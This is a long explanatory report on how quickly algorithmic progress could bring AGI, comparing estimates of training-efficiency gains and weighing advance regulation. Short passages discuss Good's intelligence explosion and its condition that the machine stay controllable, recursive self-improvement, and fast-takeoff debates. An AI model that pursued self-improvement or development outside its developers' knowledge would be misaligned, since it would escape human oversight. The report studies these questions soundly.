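# How fast algorithmic breakthroughs could bring artificial general intelligence, and whether that speed justifies regulating in advance

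## What does it mean for an algorithm to bring AGI closer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Several companies are trying to build both. How soon they succeed depends partly on how many computer chips they can buy and run, and partly on their algorithms, the procedures by which a computer learns from data. A better algorithm produces a more capable system with the same chips, so a discovery by a few researchers could bring AGI closer without anyone building a new data centre. This raises the questions of whether the time remaining could shrink to months and whether governments should write rules before it does.

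### How developers train a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. At the start of training, the weights are random and the network can do nothing useful. A training program feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, most of this training consists of predicting the next piece of a text.

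The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of developing an AI model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. They then connect the model to other software, such as web browsing tools and content filters, and release it for use within the company or by customers.

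A model's capability depends on three inputs: training compute, data and the algorithm. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. More compute allows a larger network and more training examples, and the model's error falls in a fairly regular way as compute grows. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Data is the material the model learns from. The algorithm is everything else: the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and how the developer divides compute between a larger network and more data.

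In practice, researchers find it hard to separate the algorithm from the data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) prefers the term "software progress" because much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from cleaner or better-chosen training data.

### How researchers measure a better algorithm

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that compute falls by half, efficiency doubles.

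Researchers compare two methods using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the first method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the second needs to reach the same level. If method A reaches a certain score on a coding test with 10²⁴ FLOP and method B reaches the same score with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, B needs a fifth of the compute, so its gain over A is 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to put different kinds of improvement on one scale, since five extra points on a mathematics test may represent a different advance from five on a reading test. Working from the other direction, they took a model with an improvement, estimated how much compute a model without it would need to do equally well, and divided that figure by the compute the improved model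 used. If the unimproved model would need five times as much, the gain is again 5.

With a fivefold efficiency gain, a developer can build the same model with a fifth of the compute, or use the same compute to build a model that would otherwise have needed five times as much. Ho calls training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain "effective compute".

Some methods give roughly the same gain at every scale, from a small experiment to a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Others are scale-dependent improvements, whose gain grows with compute. On a graph of capability against compute, a constant gain shifts the whole line to the left, while a scale-dependent gain makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new lines widens as compute increases.

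Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a, and measure compute in multiples of the amount at which the two perform equally. The new method then needs C^(a/b) compute to match the old method at C, so the gain is f(C) = C^(1 − a/b). If a/b is three quarters, the gain is the fourth root of C, and ten thousand times more compute makes it ten times larger without any further discovery.

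Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern in an important historical case. They trained small models of two kinds, the LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, and the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Several later refinements of the transformer together gave about the same gain at every model size they tested. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, so any figure for the scale of current systems is a long extrapolation.

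The finding also suggests that people might not recognise a great discovery when it came. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look modest in a small experiment. It could even do worse than the old method there and overtake it only in larger runs.

### Three ways the path could shrink to months

Steady efficiency gains are the least dramatic way for algorithms to bring AGI closer. As a hypothetical example, AGI might need 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Nobody knows the real number, or whether compute alone would be enough. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and developers also quadruple their training compute every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in about two years and nine months. Progress in the last few months would look like progress in the months before. Steady gains can put AGI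 within months, but only after a longer period of progress that people could have observed.

A new learning method could abruptly change this calculation. In the same example, one discovery with a 100-fold gain would cut the gap from 1,000 to 10, which the same growth would close in about eleven months. If algorithms otherwise improve threefold a year, that discovery equals a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic work. An algorithmic breakthrough is a discovery of this kind, or a tight cluster of them, equivalent to years of progress at the earlier rate.

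The new method might also do something that the old one could not do at any scale. The compute-equivalent gain then has no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, and past rates of improvement are little help in predicting when the discovery will come. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects a shift of this sort, though nobody has yet demonstrated the method he predicts. He thinks a successor to language models would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to go from random weights to AGI, so its developers could test and revise it quickly.

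The remaining way is for AI systems to do the research. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in a 1965 article (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John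 Good’s*).

Two gaps separate this passage from a forecast about AGI. Good starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas a path to AGI has to start earlier, with systems that are good at AI research but still worse than people at other tasks. He also treats the explosion as certain once the machine can improve on itself, but the process could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Determining whether it would requires mathematics and measurement.

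Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, with or without people involved. Self-sustaining acceleration is the stronger claim that AI progress keeps speeding up even when the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stops growing.

Companies do not use the term "recursive self-improvement" consistently, Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require the AI to work towards that improvement with full autonomy. Anthropic had just announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI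 said it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement is therefore already under way on the broad definition, although neither company announced a system that designs its successor alone.

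### Training time, development time and warning time

A claim that AGI is "months away" can refer to the length of a training run, the time from a discovery to a working system, or how much notice people outside the company get. These are easy to confuse and can differ by years.

Training time is the best documented. A representative of the research group Epoch AI wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that large runs often take up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI also estimates that the length of frontier runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs beyond roughly nine months do not make economic sense. A developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, and may finish ahead of one that started earlier.

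A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, lasts about 29 days. A method that needed a tenth of the compute would cut this to about three days, or let a developer with only 10,000 chips finish in the same 29.

"Trainable in months" describes an ordinary training run, so it would be true of AGI even if the method behind it had taken twenty years to find.

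Development time is the time from the discovery to a working system. Researchers must test the idea at increasing scale, fix what fails, complete the full training run, and then handle post-training and integration. Scale can slow them down even when the idea is simple. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between network size and data. A group led by Jordan Hoffmann didn't correct it until 2022, with what became known as Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes suggests the correction took this long because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

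Development time can also be shorter than a single training run, because some advances improve a finished model and need no new months-long run. Davidson and colleagues studied improvements of this kind, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or to choose among several candidate answers. Most had a gain above 5 on the relevant tests, and some above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These gains were often confined to one kind of task, and the estimates came from other researchers' published results, so no single figure deserves much weight.

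Warning time is the notice that outsiders get. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement. The developer can use the model internally during that time. A model used mainly for AI research may therefore help build its successor before outsiders know the current model exists.

There can also be years of warning. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though few readers at the time could have predicted what the architecture would lead to.

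The important quantity for governments is the transition time, which runs from the first clear sign of a decisive advance to systems that surpass top human experts. If only people inside a company know of the sign, part of that time will pass before any official learns of it.

### Making rules before or after

Legislatures and agencies write much safety law after an accident, once an inquiry has established the cause, to prevent another. Advance regulation means rules or legal powers that a government creates before the capability they are meant to govern exists. They may bind developers immediately, or take effect only after a trigger, which is an observable event or measurement agreed beforehand.

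In a written statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that developers who intend to build AI with the potential for catastrophe should have to demonstrate its safety before they fully train and deploy it. His rule would require evidence about a system that does not yet exist, whereas a rule made after harm can draw on a record of what went wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. How harmful it is to wait depends on the response time, the period between a government noticing a problem and a binding rule taking effect.

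Speed therefore matters to law only relative to how fast governments can make law. A government can wait for evidence and still act if the transition time is longer than the response time. Otherwise, only the rules and powers already in place will apply in time.

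## How fast have algorithms improved, and has the progress come in jumps?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute a language model needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By this estimate, algorithmic efficiency rose steadily, nearly tripling each year. Most researchers since have either started from this estimate or argued against it, and later work casts doubt on both the rate and the steadiness of the progress.

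### How the eight-month estimate works

Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 230 of them. The tests measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English writing. Because researchers had run the same tests for years, Ho and colleagues could compare old models with new ones.

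The analysis starts from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann's group published in 2022 with its Chinchilla work. It relates a model's error, L, to the size of the network and the amount of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the amount of text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large both became, and the other letters are constants. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows.

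Ho and colleagues then added time by assuming that better algorithms make each weight and each piece of text more effective, at a steady exponential rate. On this assumption, a network with N weights in year Y performs like a network with N × e^(r(Y − Y₀)) weights in the reference year Y₀, where r is the rate of improvement. A second rate does the same for the amount of data, D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to a single rate for compute.

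They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. When they pooled the ten best versions, the interval for the halving time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

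From 2014 to 2023, the trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Nobody has observed such a gain directly. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned against assuming that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one.

The method also has trouble separating the effects of better algorithms and more compute, because both came at the same time. Compute grew about a million-fold over those nine years, and the analysis attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote in his essay for Epoch AI that the formula also treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given date, although some plainly have better algorithms and data than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might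 be as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho called potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Where the gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations on a small transformer to test whether the 22,000-fold gain was the sum of many inventions. They replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

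Most of the components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, and all of them together gave less than a factor of 10. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate figures predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for a modern transformer over an LSTM, while the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains from separately published improvements is therefore likely to overestimate the total. Some innovations were hard to test in this set-up, including better training data and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Even with published estimates for these included, the total gain for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

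Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. In their small models, which had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. They therefore extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction to the balance between network size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

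The result falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. That remaining factor could come from better data, many small innovations or error in the extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating to more than 100,000 times as much compute. A small error in either slope would change the gain of 352 considerably. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, and better tuning might also reduce that gain. The ablation result is more reliable because it's a direct measurement, although it too applies only to small models.

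If this explanation is right, part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries is the result of growing compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a world in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. The 2024 paper's method would still show algorithmic progress, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing as compute grew.

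In a numerical example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

A smooth trend is weak evidence against jumps, because one discovery can produce years of smooth progress if its benefit grows as developers buy more chips.

### Why newer estimates are higher

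Error in predicting text is one measure of a model, but users care more about whether it can answer questions or write working code. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. Models often master a benchmark within a year or two of its release, so researchers can seldom use a single benchmark to track progress over a long period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the model's score depends on C − D, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so they could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores for 179 models. Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities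 Index.

To convert capability gains into compute savings, they used the relation C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

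The plausible range is 1 to 50. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. The central estimate is fragile because the three families contain only twelve models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a still higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score levels on a combined benchmark index, Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis, fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any model before them. Over 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval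 from 2 to 200.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly followers can match something that a leader has already done. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The follower does save compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A fast catch-up rate means that a new capability will soon take little compute to copy, which matters for laws that rely on compute thresholds. It doesn't show that the best models are improving at the same speed.

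In February 2026, Ho reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI and settled on about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His figure covers both pre-training and post-training. He was unsure of it, partly because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent improvements both help to explain so large a gain, but he wasn't convinced that they account for all of it. A more direct comparison implies a lower rate, between 2-fold and 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

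Byrnes arrives at a much lower figure by counting only improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the design of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights. Apart from the transformer itself, he puts these at less than 10-fold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. He places other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- methods that let a model handle longer texts
- tuning for particular chips and training set-ups
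- better data, including data from distillation
- changes that do not reduce to efficiency, such as the ability to process images

Byrnes argues that tuning cannot keep producing exponential gains, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Tuning can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because they are hard to connect, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then raise that share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only that the company had more chips and used them as well as before. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated algorithmic progress at about 4-fold a year in 2025.

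As a check, Byrnes examined nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. If they are about right, algorithms, tuning and data together made training a little less than twice as efficient each year, and learning algorithms alone made it about 26% more efficient each year.

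Records for training speed are hard to interpret because they can improve without anyone finding a better way for a network to learn. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, a contestant cut the record time by 9% in 2024 just by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses.

Others think Byrnes's total is too low. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to his post, credits a single new rule for adjusting weights, Muon, with a gain of about twofold. It also describes a gain of tenfold or more on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, across model families released from 2021 onwards. That gain involved neither distillation nor AI-written training data.

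The price of running a model is a separate quantity. In another paper that Byrnes cites, Gundlach's group found that algorithms cut the cost of using a model of fixed quality about 3-fold a year, once they removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation into smaller models. Distillation can make a capability much cheaper to use without making the next, more capable model any easier to train.

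| Source | What stays fixed | Annual gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, rebuilt from individual innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score, leading models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Combined benchmark score, cheapest model to reach it, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
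| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall capability, all training compute | 10 (2 to 50) |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Performance, core learning algorithm only, since 2018 | 1.3 |

Much of the spread in the table comes from these differences in what the researchers counted. The choice of what to measure can also change which current model ranks first. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

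### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden advances in 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. The researchers measured each advance by how many years of progress it represented at the trend's earlier rate. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the discovery in 1987 of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it.

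Large jumps happen, but the study doesn't show how common they are across all technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. In an earlier review of arguments about AGI, AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are rare, but it treated the question as open.

Nuclear weapons also show the limits of extrapolation. Nobody could have predicted their power from the past rate of improvement in explosives, because no earlier explosive released energy from the atomic nucleus.

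### The transformer

The transformer is the best candidate for a jump in modern AI, but estimates of its size differ widely. In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They equate this with nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77 for a modern transformer over an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. At the rate of progress in the 2024 paper, a gain of that size would take more than four years.

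On either figure, the transformer was worth years of earlier progress, so it counts as an algorithmic breakthrough. The historical trend also shows some sign of it. Ho and colleagues compared the pace of progress before and after various dates and found a pronounced increase after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They found little change around the other dates, although their data could not rule out smaller changes.

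The transformer's practical effect still arrived slowly. If the gain grows with compute, as the small-scale experiments suggest, then much of the benefit was unavailable in 2017 because developers first had to build much larger models. Ho and colleagues add that the transformer may have made large amounts of compute worth buying, in which case it also caused part of the later growth in spending. The transformer would then be more important than its compute-equivalent gain suggests, and how quickly that importance became clear would have depended on money and chips.

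### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a more recent case, and their effect came faster. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed on the order of 10 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. This somewhat overstates the advantage of reasoning models, because they use far more compute each time they answer a question. The gain was also measured on problems with clear right answers, and may be smaller on other problems.

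METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has a broader measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. METR has people attempt many of the tasks, which are mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the model can manage. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

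In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. That is about 3.6-fold growth a year since 2019 and about 17-fold since 2024.

The benchmark scale in the 2025 paper shows a similar change. Ho and colleagues found that the best fit for a break in the trend was April 2024, after which the capabilities of leading models rose 1.95 times as fast as before. That date is a few months too early for reasoning models to have caused the change, but the method is imprecise. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. There is better evidence linking the change to reasoning models: every model that set a new record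 on the scale after October 2024 was one.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post subtitled *Now 10x/Year*, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will fade. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, they can increase it only as fast as total training compute. The post calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, instead of the earlier 7, would make horizons about 10 times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to about two extra years of progress. On this account, reasoning models were a breakthrough in total effect, but the gain was spread over two years of faster growth.

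METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its set of tasks. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

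The predicted slowdown has become difficult to test because the tasks are now too easy for the best models. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The fast trend since 2024 therefore describes work that a computer can check, which is also the work best suited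 to reinforcement learning.

### A jump that shrinks on inspection

Some apparent jumps come from the choice of models to compare. In mid-2025, xAI released Grok 4, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about equally well but used about a fifth of the training compute. As Ho notes for Epoch AI, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

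Algorithms are very unlikely to have improved fivefold in the month between the two releases. OpenAI's methods may already have been more efficient when xAI was training Grok 4, in which case the comparison measures a difference between two companies and is weak evidence about progress over time.

The same problem affects Scher's method, which starts each line with the first model to reach a given score. If that model used more compute than it needed, the next efficient model makes progress look sudden. At one score level, the fitted line implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Scher's median of 16-fold a year is much less sensitive to such cases than the average of 60-fold.

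A sudden fall in the compute needed for a capability is therefore not enough to identify a breakthrough. Researchers also need to know whether the new model is more efficient than the best earlier methods and whether its developer trained it on the outputs of a larger model.

### How large and how rare the gains have been

Most discoveries are small. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements. He put many of these at about 1.2-fold, some at about 2-fold, and one "every once in a while" at about 10-fold. The published measurements fit this pattern. Mixture-of-experts designs and Muon each give about a 2-fold improvement, and the Chinchilla correction gives a 2- to 4-fold improvement at the scale of large models.

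Only two of the changes described here, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, plausibly brought a 10-fold gain across a wide range of tasks. That suggests roughly one or two such discoveries a decade, but two cases are too few to give a reliable frequency, and companies may have kept other large gains secret.

Whether a 10-fold gain counts as a breakthrough depends on how fast everything else is improving. Such a gain equals about two years and four months of ordinary progress at 2.7-fold a year, but only one year at Ho's more recent estimate of 10-fold a year. If the higher estimate is right, a discovery now has to bring a much larger gain than the transformer seemed to bring in 2017 to stand out from the trend.

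A 100-fold gain from the moment of discovery would exceed the central estimates for both. The transformer's gain exceeds 100-fold only in the extrapolation to 2023, after six years in which developers greatly increased their compute.

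## Could a new learning method make AGI trainable in months?

The transformer and reasoning models each brought a gain of perhaps 10-fold when researchers first adopted them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a much larger gain. He predicts that somebody will eventually find a method that trains AGI from scratch with about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. He thinks the method would go from looking irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in zero to two years.

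His forecast belongs to an older dispute. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a system that improved itself from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. Hanson thought technical progress comes from many modest innovations spread across many organisations, so no single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later expressed the gradual view in measurable terms. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so AI would visibly transform the economy before the fastest changes arrived.

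Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the speed but gives a different reason. He thinks the change would be sudden even if AI systems did nothing to improve themselves.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts his argument with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The same brain design has produced farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles the tasks early humans faced. The instructions for building a brain must also fit into the human genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet worked out.

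Human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence that its algorithm is simple. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, and a computer program of that length would be enormous.

Byrnes's next premise is that language models lack this core. In his view, they owe most of their abilities to imitating human text, and researchers make up for the missing core with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He says language models will never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

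He then argues that the missing algorithm would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even to train it.

The last premise is that very little research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. Byrnes suggests 0 to 30 person-years, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* describes millions of person-years of work over the same gap. A system that learns without copying people has to build its own understanding from nothing. Byrnes reasons that if it can reach the human level that way, more training and a little more work should take it further. Its developers could also add neurons, raise its speed or make copies. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

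The 30 person-years do not include finding the method or getting it to do something that language models cannot. Byrnes thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he is not confident even in that range.

### How much compute a lifetime of learning takes

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then growing up and learning a profession over thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds) takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 80 years to do this much computation. A thousand chips would take about a month, and 10,000 would take about three days.

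The brain's speed is the least certain number here. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who counted the signals that pass between neurons. Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, assumed that each carries 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

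| Brain's operations a second | Operations in 30 years | Time on 1 chip | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 9½ months | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 8 years | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 80 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 8,000 years | 8 years | 29 days |

Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit. He expects programmers to reproduce the brain's learning algorithm without simulating its neurons, which would take far less computation. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Other forecasters gave much higher estimates. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AGI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years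 after its first demonstration.

Even the highest estimate in the table is no more than the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as the brain, several companies could already afford to train a model with it. Existing methods are evidently much less efficient, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the middle estimate for a human lifetime, and was not AGI.

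Ajeya Cotra used the same calculation in a 2020 forecast of when AGI would arrive. Her "lifetime anchor" came to about 10²⁴ FLOP, but she gave it only 5% of the weight. She based most of her forecast on the compute that ordinary neural networks seemed likely to need.

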